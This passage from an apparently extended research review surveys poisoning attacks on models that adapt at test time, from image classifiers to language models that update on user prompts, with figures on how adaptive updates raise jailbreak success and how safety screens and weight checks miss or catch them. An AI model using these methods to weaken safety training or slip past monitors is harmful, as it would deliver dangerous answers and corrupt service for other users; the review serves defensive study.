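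Su and colleagues tested two kinds of poison. The first makes the model spread its probability evenly over all the wrong classes, so whichever class Tent favours when it lowers the entropy will be wrong. TePA's images don't guarantee this, because a model can be very uncertain and still lean towards the right answer. The second makes the model confident in a wrong class, to get past adaptation methods that ignore uncertain inputs. It pairs each true class with a different wrong one, so that the model does not start giving the same answer to every input.

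The table shows error rates on honest users' images from CIFAR-10-C, with DIA and TePA modified to obey the new rules. The adaptation method EATA skips uncertain inputs. CoTTA uses a slow-moving average of past weights to guide its updates, among other safeguards.

| Method | No attack | DIA | TePA | Uncertain poison | Confident poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
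| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |

Without any adaptation, the error was 43.8%. Under the strongest attack, the error with Tent was much higher than that, while CoTTA kept nearly all the benefit of adapting.

So the claim that earlier work overstated the risk holds for CoTTA on this benchmark but not for Tent. CoTTA was less secure in other tests. When the attacker concentrated the poison in a short period, CoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 16.2% to 20.9%. On ImageNet-C, the same timing combined with an older technique for evasion attacks raised its error from 62.5% to 72.4%.

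DIA's poor results are only weak evidence that it was never dangerous. Su and colleagues describe placing poisoned batches between honest users' batches. If honest and malicious images did not share batches, DIA could not use the batch statistics it was designed to exploit. Wu and colleagues' test with stand-in images suggests that DIA may depend more on sharing a batch with other people's inputs than on seeing them.

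The new rules also give the attacker some large advantages. The attacker supplied half of all inputs and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is easy to see on a clean photograph, although heavy damage to the images partly hides it. With smaller shares of poisoned inputs, the results depended on the method. At 10%, Tent's error still rose from 20.7% to 39.2%, but EATA's rose only from 18.0% to 22.2%, even with the confident poison that works best against it.

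Keeping the current weights secret gave Tent little protection. The uncertain poison caused an error of 73.9% when the attacker used the surrogate and 73.6% when the attacker had the real weights. A simpler version, designed on the starting model with no feedback from the service, caused an error of 63.0%. If the service returned only its top answer, without probabilities, the surrogate would be harder to update, but the attacker could use the simpler version instead.

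A high error rate in a long-running Tent model is poor evidence of poisoning, because Tent can fail without an attack. On CIFAR-100-C, its error was 60.3% with no attack, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted model. One of the older attacks even reduced Tent's error to 33.9%.

### Making only triggered images fail

An attack that makes most answers wrong will soon attract complaints. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, tried to make a model fail only on images that carry a trigger, whatever their class. The trigger could be a patch on a physical object that a victim photographs, though the experiments added it digitally. The attacker separately submits slightly altered images to the same service.

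The attacker knows the starting model but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's inputs. To design the altered images, the attacker simulates many batches using their own data. In each batch, some images carry the trigger and stand in for the victims, some carry the alterations being developed, and the rest stand in for ordinary users' inputs. The attacker then adjusts the alterations to make the model assign the target label to triggered images while keeping its predictions for ordinary images close to what they would be without the attack.

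A simplified case shows how statistics shared by the whole batch could single out triggered images. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 across a batch, and the trigger raises it to 8 in one image. The layer normalises the 8 to 4. If the attacker's images make up half the batch and all have a value of 0, the variance halves and the standard deviation falls to 1.41, so the layer now normalises the 8 to 5.7. An ordinary image with a value of 1 moves only from 0.5 to 0.7, so the attacker has amplified the trigger while barely affecting the ordinary image.

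The two goals still conflicted in nearly every step of the optimisation. When Nguyen and Nguyen added them, the attack succeeded 37.7% of the time. It succeeded 91.0% of the time when they gave priority to the target label and limited how far the second goal could pull the alterations away from it.

Depending on the adaptation method, the success rate on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 89.6% to 95.9% with a wave trigger and from 79.3% to 93.3% with a patch. Without the attack, about 3% of triggered images got the target label. With the wave, success was lower on CIFAR-100-C (66.9% to 81.5%) and higher on ImageNet-C (95.2% to 97.0%).

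#### What an operator could notice

Without correct labels, the operator cannot see that accuracy on triggered images has collapsed, but can monitor the model's predictions, for example by counting how often it predicts each class.

Nguyen and Nguyen measured the change in those counts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their attack produced a divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for FCA, an earlier attack by Rifat and colleagues (2025) that steers whole classes towards a target. FCA assumes that the attacker knows only the starting model and cannot see other users' data. It was not designed for triggers, and in its original form it made the model assign the target label to only 5% to 8% of triggered CIFAR-10-C images. Nguyen and Nguyen raised that to between 50% and 63% by running FCA inside their own simulation.

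With ten equally common classes, a divergence of 0.006 corresponds to the target class rising from 10% of predictions to about 13.5% while the others shrink equally. A divergence of 0.03 corresponds to a rise to about 18%. In a batch of 200, a 10% share varies by about two percentage points by chance, so an operator looking at one batch would probably miss the smaller rise and might well notice the larger one.

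Over ten batches, chance variation falls to about 0.7 points, so a steady rise of 3.5 points would stand out. But the operator would have to know what share to expect, as with counting annotators' labels in active learning.

Other statistics changed more. One of them measures how often the model gives different answers to an image and a slightly modified copy, and scores the difference between that rate and the rate under normal adaptation. A score of zero means no change. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack scored 21.1 and the modified FCA scored 28.1. An operator who ran this check might notice that something was wrong, but the check would not reveal the trigger.

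#### The shared batch

The attack works only if the attacker's images and the triggered image are in the same batch. This form of the attack would not affect a service that never mixes different customers' images in a batch. It also would not affect a car that adapts only to its own camera, unless the attacker could get altered image files into the car's system.

In the main experiments, the attacker also supplied half of each batch. On a public service, that would mean sending as many images as all the other users combined. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, the average success rate fell to about 60%. When the share was usually close to 10%, the success rate was about 38%, which is far below 90% but would still be worrying for a service that makes important decisions.

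An attacker who knows when the victim will submit an image needs to fill only one batch. Otherwise the attacker has to keep sending images and wait. If the attacker could fill half of one batch in ten, and the victim's image arrived at a random time, the chance of success would be roughly

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.03 ≈ 12%.

This assumes that the effect does not carry over from one batch to the next. Nguyen and Nguyen designed the alterations to work through the shared statistics, which the service recalculates for every batch. They do not report testing whether the trigger still works after the attacker stops. They compare the result to a backdoor, but the model may never learn a lasting rule about the trigger.

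### Poison that spreads between devices

Some systems adapt on users' own devices and share what they learn. Each car in a fleet might adapt its sign classifier to the roads it drives on and send the changes in its weights, but no images, to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends a new model to every car. This is a form of federated learning, and it lets poison travel without a shared batch. If device i adapts to nᵢ inputs and its weights change by Δθᵢ, the new shared model is

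θ_new = θ_old + η Σ (nᵢ / n) Δθᵢ,

where n is the total number of inputs and η is again a step size. A malicious device can adapt to poisoned images, and the average passes part of the damage to everyone else.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adapting Su and colleagues' attack. The attacker receives the shared model in every round but cannot see other devices' data or updates. In the main experiment, five of the ten devices were malicious and poisoned half the images in each of their batches, so a quarter of all images were poisoned. The table shows the honest devices' accuracy when the server used simple averaging.

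| Dataset and method | No attack | Attack, no sharing | Attack, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 81.2% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 81.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 68.1% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 65.9% | 61.7% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-100-C, the attack removed most or all of the benefit of adapting, since the unadapted model was about 53% accurate. The damage on CIFAR-10-C was modest, given that the attacker controlled half the devices.

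CoTTA lost more accuracy than Tent here, whereas Su and colleagues found it much more robust. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to CoTTA updating more of the model's parameters, but their figures give some reason to doubt that explanation. When devices did not share updates, poison on one device could not reach another, yet the honest CoTTA devices still did three to four points worse than in the test without an attack. Something other than the spread of poison must have caused that part of the loss. Measured against the attack without sharing, sharing lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 3.6 points for CoTTA and 3.0 for Tent, and on CIFAR-100-C by 11.1 points for CoTTA and 12.0 for Tent. By that measure the two methods were about equally vulnerable, which still contradicts CoTTA's large advantage on a single shared model.

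Overall accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10-C was also lower with smaller batches, falling from 78.2% with 200 images per batch to 71.1% with ten. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to large batches diluting the poison, but half of each malicious batch was poisoned at every size. The smaller batches had noisier statistics and needed 1,500 rounds of sharing instead of 75, and either difference could have lowered accuracy. A comparison with honest devices using the same small batches would show how much of the loss came from the attack.

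## Attacks on language models that learn from their users' prompts

When a large language model learns from its users' prompts, one prompt can affect its later answers, even though the model generally has no shared batch statistics to attack. Most experiments test whether an attacker can use this to weaken safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call a prompt that gets past this training a jailbreak.

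The danger depends on how long the service keeps each update and who uses the updated model. A service might discard an update after one answer, keep it until the end of a conversation, or keep it in the model that serves all users.

### Learning to predict the prompt

TLM, the method of Hu and colleagues, trains a model to predict the text of its prompts, which lowers their perplexity. It freezes the original weights W and learns a small adapter BA, the product of two narrow matrices, so that a layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Deleting the adapter undoes everything the model has learned from its prompts.

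TLM skips prompts with a perplexity below about 20, because the model already predicts them well. Skipping them saves computation but blocks few malicious prompts. In the chat experiments described below, at most 2% of those fell under the threshold.

Hu and colleagues also tested an online version that updates one adapter after every 100 inputs and uses it for the inputs that follow. This version improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores in all four specialist subjects they tried. If the inputs came from different people, each person's prompts would affect the answers others received.

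### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) gives a reward of 1 to each sampled answer that matches the majority answer and 0 to the rest.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability p = 0.6 and complies the rest of the time, and the vote counts only these two answers. Refusals will probably win, so the expected reward is p. If z = log(p / (1 − p)) is the model's preference for refusing, a gradient step gives

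z ← z + ηp(1 − p).

With a step size η of 1, the probability of refusal rises from 0.60 to 0.66 after one step and to 0.89 after ten. If the model started with a 0.60 probability of complying instead, that probability would rise by the same amounts. The reward depends only on how common an answer is, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

The same rule can improve mathematical accuracy even when the vote often picks a wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues found that, early in training on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them did not match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly earned no reward.

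This protection fails when many of the wrong answers are the same. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards a popular wrong answer, which makes it more common and more likely to win later votes. Wrong majorities were much more frequent on harder questions. *CoRE* (2026) likewise attributes the method's tolerance of wrong majorities to errors being scattered across different answers.

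### Harmful prompts among maths questions

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of harmful prompts in the training stream. They applied test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from the AMC mathematics competition. They added about 50 harmful prompts, equal to 60% of the number of maths questions. Harmful prompts therefore made up 37.5% of the mixture (0.6/1.6), which is the poisoning rate as usually defined.

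The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to separate test prompts, before and after training. Each column is for a different collection of harmful prompts, which supplied both the additions and the test prompts. The last collection contains prompts that other researchers had tuned to jailbreak Llama-3-8B.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
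| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Compliance fell in 13 of the 15 cases and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies the behaviour that dominated before training. That fits most of the results, but of the three models that complied with most of the Llama artifacts before training, only one became more compliant, and another fell from 74% to 0%.

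They attribute the asymmetry to the method's voting on labels taken from the end of each answer. Harmful answers have more varied endings than refusals, which tend to end in the same few ways. If 24 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending and the other 40 are harmful answers with varied endings, refusal wins the vote. This could explain the fall from 74% to 0%, but not why the larger Qwen model changed in the opposite direction, unless that model's harmful answers ended more alike.

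Khattar and colleagues also tried giving the same empty label to every answer without a number. In preliminary tests, this strengthened the shift towards refusal for only some combinations of model and prompt collection. The way the software extracts answers may therefore affect safety as much as the model's original behaviour does.

The added prompts do not account for every change in the table. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on maths alone, its compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5%, a larger drop than when harmful prompts were mixed in. In the other 14 cases, training on maths alone changed compliance by at most six percentage points.

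#### The loss of mathematical accuracy

In all 15 cases, mathematical accuracy was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training on maths alone. The Qwen models still improved on their untrained versions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, rose from 24.0% to 37.7% with maths alone and to 32.3–36.0% with harmful prompts added. The Llama models ended below their untrained accuracy in eight of nine cases, and Llama-3-8B got no questions right after training with the Llama artifacts.

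Part of the loss may come from less maths training. Khattar and colleagues extended training from 250 steps to 350 to make up for the extra prompts, but if the software drew prompts evenly from the mixture, the models still trained on about an eighth fewer maths questions. That difference seems too small to explain the largest losses.

Another possible cause, based on the training logs, is that models began to reuse stock phrases. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, often answered that a question was "a classic problem" whose answer was 0. These phrases also make the falls in compliance harder to interpret. A model that answers everything with stock phrases will rarely write a useful harmful answer, so its compliance rate will be low even if it has not become better at distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones.

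Harmless prompts could make the models less safe. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with 50 ordinary instructions, compliance with the jailbreak prompts in JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. They suggest that test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewarded the models for following instructions, including harmful ones.

#### A filter that accepts only numbers

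Khattar and colleagues also designed prompts to exploit the voting rule. These raised Llama-3-8B's compliance on JailbreakV-28k from about 1% to 45%, and its accuracy on AMC questions fell to 3.3%. But with a different collection of harmful prompts, the same model's compliance rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its usual level.

The filter they tested withheld the reward whenever the majority answer was not a number. With ordinary harmful prompts, it prevented both the change in compliance and the loss of mathematical accuracy on Qwen2.5-0.5B. It failed against the specially designed prompts on both Qwen models, because the answers to those prompts included a number for the vote. The filter checks the format of an answer, so it cannot detect harmful content in the rest of the answer. It would also stop a general-purpose assistant from learning from any question without a numerical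 answer.

### An adapter that lasts for one conversation

TTRL needs answers it can compare, whereas TLM can learn from any text. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated chat service that uses TLM. The service starts each conversation with a new adapter, updates it on every user prompt but not on the model's replies, and deletes it when the conversation ends. The attacker is an ordinary user who knows that the service adapts but sees only its answers.

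For each of 100 harmful requests, Feng and colleagues prepared a fixed sequence of twelve prompts. The first eleven updated the adapter, and the twelfth was the harmful request, which the model answered without training on it. They ran each sequence once with updates on and once with updates off. A long conversation can jailbreak a model without changing its weights, so the comparison measures how much the updates add.

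The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. A separate language model scored the answers by how fully they met the request. In the last two columns, a request counts as successful if at least one of ten sampled answers met the standard.

| Model | One answer, updates off | One answer, updates on | Ten answers, updates off | Ten answers, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
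| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updates raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for one answer and 22 for ten. With 100 requests per model, chance could account for some of any single difference, but the rate rose in all eight comparisons. The ten-answer rate more than doubled for the two models that had been most resistant before the updates.

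#### Updating on other text

Updating on any text might have weakened the models. To check this, Feng and colleagues had each model answer the same attack prompts but update instead on harmless prompts about the same topic, harmful prompts about another topic, or unrelated harmless instructions.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the ten-answer success rates with these replacements were 30%, 26% and 21% respectively. The rate was 51% when the model learned from the attack prompts and 20% without updates. Across the four models, the ten-answer rate with every replacement stayed within 11 points of the rate without updates, and was sometimes lower. Most of the increase therefore came from learning text that was both harmful and close to the final request.

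The updates worked partly by changing the conversation. An adapted model may give different replies before the final request, and those replies influence its answer to that request. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Feng and colleagues separated this effect from the direct effect of the updated weights by combining the adapter from one session with the conversation from another.

| Conversation taken from | Adapter for the final answer | One answer | Ten answers |
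|---|---|---|---|
| Session without updates | None | 59% | 67% |
| Session without updates | Adapted | 66% | 71% |
| Session with updates | None | 60% | 80% |
| Session with updates | Adapted | 73% | 85% |

With ten answers, the altered conversation accounted for more of the increase than the adapter did at the end, but with one answer the adapter accounted for more. Both effects began with the updates, but if a provider reset the weights just before the final request, the altered conversation would remain.

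The conversation contributed far more to the attack's success than the updates did. When Qwen3-8B received only the final request, a single answer succeeded 1% of the time without the adapter and 8% with it. The adapter had little effect on the other 99 harmful requests, raising success from 1% to 2.1% when they were also asked without a conversation.

### Screening the prompts and checking the weights

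Feng and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first was Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, which they applied to each of the first eleven prompts. It flagged all 100 attack sequences before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh prompts. This result does not show how often Qwen3Guard would flag ordinary conversations, and it would be of limited use if it interrupted many of them.

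A subtler attacker might avoid openly harmful prompts until the end. Feng and colleagues tried two existing jailbreak methods of this kind, but neither gained consistently from the updates. With one, turning updates on changed the ten-answer success rate by −16 to +4 points, depending on the model. So an attacker may face a trade-off, because text harmful enough to train the adapter is also easier to recognise. The experiments do not rule out prompts that train the adapter and still evade the screen, because nobody tuned the attack against it.

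The other safeguard checks the weights instead of the text. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, proposed measuring how an update changes the perplexity of 100 harmful answers that the provider keeps secret. If Dᵢ is the fall in perplexity for answer i, the detector computes

d = mean(D) / standard deviation(D)

and raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold. In their own tests, the attacker supplied harmful training examples for a single request. The detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless requests.

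In tests by Feng and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, the perplexity check caught none of the 100 attack sequences, 73 of which succeeded. They explain that the adapter mainly affected the request in its own conversation, so perplexity did not fall consistently across the 100 reference answers.

Such uneven changes score lower under the formula. Suppose an update lowers perplexity by 10 for ten of the 100 reference answers and doesn't affect the rest. The mean fall is 1 and the standard deviation is about 3, so d ≈ 0.33, well below this model's threshold of 0.77. The same mean fall with a standard deviation of 1 would give d = 1.0 and raise an alarm.

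Recalibrating the threshold did not help. When Feng and colleagues checked each update separately, the original threshold flagged 80% of attack sequences but also 81% of ordinary conversations. A check designed to detect broad damage to safety training may therefore be poor at finding an update aimed at one request.

Screening is also more useful in a chat service that deletes each adapter when its conversation ends. Several malicious prompts may have changed the weights by the time screening flags the sequence, but ending the conversation removes their effect. A service with one adapter for all users would have to screen each prompt before learning from it or find a way to undo earlier updates.

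### Small models and separate adapters

All the models in both sets of attack experiments have public weights and at most about 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be harder to weaken in this way. Antonelli and colleagues tested a service that learns from a plain harmful prompt, answers it and then discards the update. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten rose from 2% to 24% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 4% to 8% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and it did not rise for Qwen3-32B.

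The learning settings were not tuned separately for the larger models, so the effect may have been underestimated. When the attacker could supply example answers as well as prompts, the rate reached 94% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A model's size therefore gives limited reassurance when users control more than their prompts.

In the chat service that Feng and colleagues simulated, the attacker gets an answer that the service should have refused, but no other user's model changes. The attack can still be dangerous if the answer helps the attacker hurt somebody, but it is a different threat from poisoning that gives honest users bad answers.

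A service can keep what it learns after a conversation ends without combining data from different users. *WASP* (2026) maintains a separate adapter for each person on top of a frozen shared model and updates that adapter as new conversations arrive. An attacker's own prompts would then affect only the attacker's adapter, though the effect could last beyond one conversation. Someone else's text might still enter a person's adapter if that person pasted it into a prompt. Neither Khattar and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested this route.

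### Updates that reach other users

Some systems already learn from live use. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on users' replies and corrections. Its personal agents run on people's own devices, and its general agents run on cloud services. Cursor's update loop releases each new version to all its customers.

No published experiment appears to show one user's unlabelled prompts making a shared language model less safe for other users. Khattar and colleagues came close by training one model on a mixture of prompts and testing it on different ones. If several people had sent those prompts, the people asking maths questions would have received worse answers. But harmful prompts made up more than a third of the mixture, and few attackers could supply that much of a busy service's traffic. The narrow effect that Feng and colleagues measured also gives some reason to doubt that eleven prompts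 would do much to other people's conversations.

Shared weights make any damage harder to undo. *User as Engram* (2026) involved no attacker, but it found that an adapter trained on one person's facts made a small model much worse at predicting unrelated text, more than tripling its bits per byte on average. Such interference builds up in an adapter that several people share, and the provider cannot separate one person's contribution from the rest. Deleting the whole adapter would remove the poison, but also everything the model had learned from honest users.

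The evidence that an attacker can harm other users is stronger for systems that learn from more than prompts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker voting on the answers of a model that its provider retrains on all users' votes. When 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before.

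When the model answered freely, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers, even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Insecure code was easier to teach. After training with 200 poisoned examples, the model produced it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than overriding what it has learned.

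The clearest 2026 result on shared updates comes from *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a safety classifier that a provider retrains on jailbreaks submitted by users. Poisoning 1% of the classifier's training data could make it block nearly all harmless queries of a chosen kind, whoever sent them.

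## Defences and what they cost the adaptation

An operator can defend against poisoning before the model uses an input, while the model computes an update, or before the updated model goes into service. Most defences also limit what the model learns from clean inputs. Evaluating a defence therefore requires the model's error rate with the defence under attack, with the defence but no attack, and without adaptation.

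### Before the model uses an input

Many adaptation methods already skip inputs whose predictions have high entropy or low confidence. Su and colleagues tested a filter that accepts only predictions with entropy below 0.05 × log K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the threshold is about 0.12, so a prediction passes only if it gives one class a probability of roughly 98% or more.

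On CIFAR-10-C, adding this filter to plain entropy minimisation cut the error on honest users' images from 73.9% to 35.9% when the poison made the model uncertain. When the poison made the model confident in a wrong class, the error fell only from 54.1% to 46.2%, still above the unadapted model's 43.8%.

An entropy filter measures the model's confidence in its predictions, and an attacker can design inputs that produce high confidence. Park, Hwang and colleagues (*MedBN*, 2024) examined two adaptation methods with such filters. Malicious inputs made up 20% of each batch before filtering and still at least 15% afterwards. The poisoned inputs that Nguyen and Nguyen designed had lower entropy than benign ones, so a stricter threshold would remove benign inputs first. With a wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C, their attack had success rates of 90.2% and 95.9% against two methods that filter by entropy,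 and 89.6% against Tent, which has no filter.

Filtering may also come too late. The network has to process the whole batch to produce the predictions that the filter uses, and by then the poison has changed the normalisation statistics. Skipping an input in the gradient step does not correct the predictions for the other inputs. The operator could remove the suspicious inputs and rerun the batch, but that requires a second pass through the network.

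#### Cleaning the images

An attacker's changes to an image often consist of fine detail, which JPEG compression partly removes. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested compression on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which the shift is a real change of style instead of artificial damage. The attacker used a separate model to design small changes to the images. When every image was changed this way, Tent's accuracy was 27.8%, and compressing the images first raised it to 75.8%. On clean images, compression lowered Tent's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

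These figures reflect evasion more than poisoning, because they include accuracy on the attacker's altered images. The unadapted model's accuracy also fell, from 80.1% to 37.6%, even though its inputs cannot poison it. Compression would probably be less effective against a large, smooth trigger such as a faint wave.

#### Provenance and contribution limits

A provenance check establishes where an input came from. A carmaker could have its cameras cryptographically sign each image, and its servers could reject any file without a valid signature. This would keep out altered files, but not pictures of altered road signs. It would also exclude legitimate pictures from other cameras, which may be the only pictures available from some Polish roads.

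Limiting each contributor's share of a batch should help against attacks on batch statistics, and it doesn't require judging the images. When Park and colleagues cut the malicious inputs in a batch of 200 from 40 to ten, attack success fell from 84.0% to 21.6%. Wu and colleagues had found a similar drop. If each account could supply at most two inputs per batch, an attacker who wanted 40 would need 20 accounts.

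The limit on each account's data also discards data from honest contributors who supply a lot, such as a delivery company with cameras in hundreds of vans. How much this slows adaptation depends on how unevenly honest users contribute, which no one appears to have published measurements of. If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, the operator would also have to limit each account's total over time.

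#### Unpredictable selection

For active learning, Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing the acquisition function at random or combining several, so that an attacker cannot tune images for a known rule. They did not test this, and no one else appears to have published a test. The nearest evidence is their random-selection baseline, which reduced the wave attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 43.7% to 16.4% at the lower poisoning rate.

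Mixing entropy-based and random selection might help much less. Suppose the operator chooses half of each batch of 100 by entropy and half at random. In the CIFAR-10 tests, about 45 of the 100 images with the highest entropy were poisoned. If the poisoned images were spread evenly through the ranking, the top 50 would contain about 22 of them. If the attacker's tuning had pushed them all to the top, the operator would still select all 45.

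Margin selection labelled 18 poisoned images in total but still allowed an attack success rate of 30.0%. Annotators would spend half their time on images chosen without regard to how much the model could learn from them.

### While the model computes an update

The method that Park and colleagues propose, MedBN, replaces the batch mean in each normalisation layer with the median. The layer computes

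c = median(x) and s² = mean((x − c)²),

and uses c and s in place of the usual mean and standard deviation.

In the earlier batch of 200, ten malicious inputs with an activation of 10 moved the mean from 0 to 0.5. If the 190 ordinary activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the median moves only to about 0.07. A single input can move the mean any distance, but Park and colleagues prove that malicious inputs cannot push the median outside the range of the ordinary activations if they make up less than half of the batch.

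The spread has no such protection, because s² is still a mean. In the example, s is about 2.43, slightly more than the 2.39 from ordinary normalisation. An activation of 1 becomes 0.38 and −1 becomes −0.44, so the gap between them is still 0.82 instead of 2. Ten inputs with an activation of 100 would raise s to about 22.

Despite this, MedBN greatly reduced the success of targeted attacks. The table shows results for a model that recomputes its statistics for each batch of 200 but does not take gradient steps.

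| Dataset and malicious inputs | Attack success, mean | Attack success, MedBN | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 40 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C, 20 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Defending the model lowered its accuracy slightly on the two CIFAR sets and by about three percentage points on ImageNet-C. Protection weakened as the share of malicious inputs grew. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 7.1% of the time with ten malicious inputs and 38.3% of the time with 80.

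Park and colleagues also tried protecting the spread by measuring it as the median distance from c. This reduced attack success on CIFAR-10-C to 2.9%, but it raised the error on ImageNet-C from 66.6% to 85.1% when there was no attack. Part of that increase may occur because the median distance is only about 0.67 standard deviations for normally distributed values, and their formula does not correct for this.

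Averaging the statistics over time gave similar protection on CIFAR-10-C. When each update kept 80% of the old statistics, the attack succeeded 18.2% of the time, and adding MedBN cut this to 8.7%. However, averaged statistics lag behind changes in the data. If a car suddenly drives into fog, statistics from before the fog still have a weight of 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% after five batches.

#### The 2026 attack on MedBN

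Nguyen and Nguyen's May 2026 attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. They explain that MedBN's median mainly makes poison harder to design. Small changes to any value other than the middle one don't move the median, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. They get around this by designing the poison on the original model, with ordinary normalisation.

The unprotected spread may also have helped the attack. In the earlier simplified account, the attacker filled half the batch with values of 0, which lowered the standard deviation from 2 to 1.41 and amplified the trigger. If the median stays at 0, MedBN's standard deviation falls by the same amount and amplifies the trigger just as much. The attacker also supplied half of each batch in the main experiments, and the proof for the median covers only smaller shares.

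Park and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to get past MedBN by matching the median of the malicious inputs to that of the benign ones. The attack succeeded only 7.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence for the defence, because the added goal of matching medians also cut the attack's success against ordinary normalisation from 72.4% to 31.9%.

#### Averaging, augmentation and restoration

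Other defences limit how far the weights can move. Weight averaging keeps a second, slower copy of the model and uses it to guide the updates. In the version that Su and colleagues tested, each update changes the copy by

θ_slow ← 0.999 θ_slow + 0.001 θ.

If poison shifts θ and keeps it there, the slow copy moves about 5% of the way to the new value after 50 updates and half after roughly 700. What the model learns from clean data reaches the slow copy with the same delay.

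Augmentation makes altered copies of each input and trains the model to give them the same prediction as the original. This can disrupt poison that depends on exact pixel values. Random restoration gives each weight a 1% chance of returning to its original value at every update. Half the weights are reset at least once in 69 updates, which removes both old poison and useful learning.

Su and colleagues added these defences to entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the error on honest users' images. The unadapted model's error was 43.8%.

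| Defences | Confident poison | Uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Restoration | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| Entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Filter, augmentation and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

Against confident poison, restoration alone cut the error by 24.4 percentage points, and adding augmentation to the filter cut it by 22.2. Restoration added nothing to the other three defences combined. Su and colleagues added the defences in a fixed order, so the table does not show what augmentation or averaging would do alone. It also gives no error rates without an attack, so the harm each combination does to ordinary adaptation is unknown.

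Without an attack, CoTTA, which combines averaging, augmentation and restoration, had a lower error than Tent (16.5% against 19.7%). These defences therefore need not reduce accuracy on this benchmark. One likely reason is that much of the benefit there comes from recomputing the batch statistics, which weight averaging does not delay.

CoTTA also limited Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to a success rate of about 13%. When the attacker blurred, cropped or flipped the poisoned images, the rate rose to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen believe that such images push the weights in a consistent direction, so their effect builds up in the slow copy. Alternatively, the poison may survive CoTTA's own augmentation better. Nguyen and Nguyen did not optimise the attack against weight averaging, so an attacker who did might exceed 41%.

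#### Combining several versions of an image

Koziak and Guo's defence, SAFER, makes four randomly altered copies of each image, all with some blurring or similar smoothing. It compares the features of all five versions, drops the version that agrees least with the others and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. Tent then minimises the entropy of this average.

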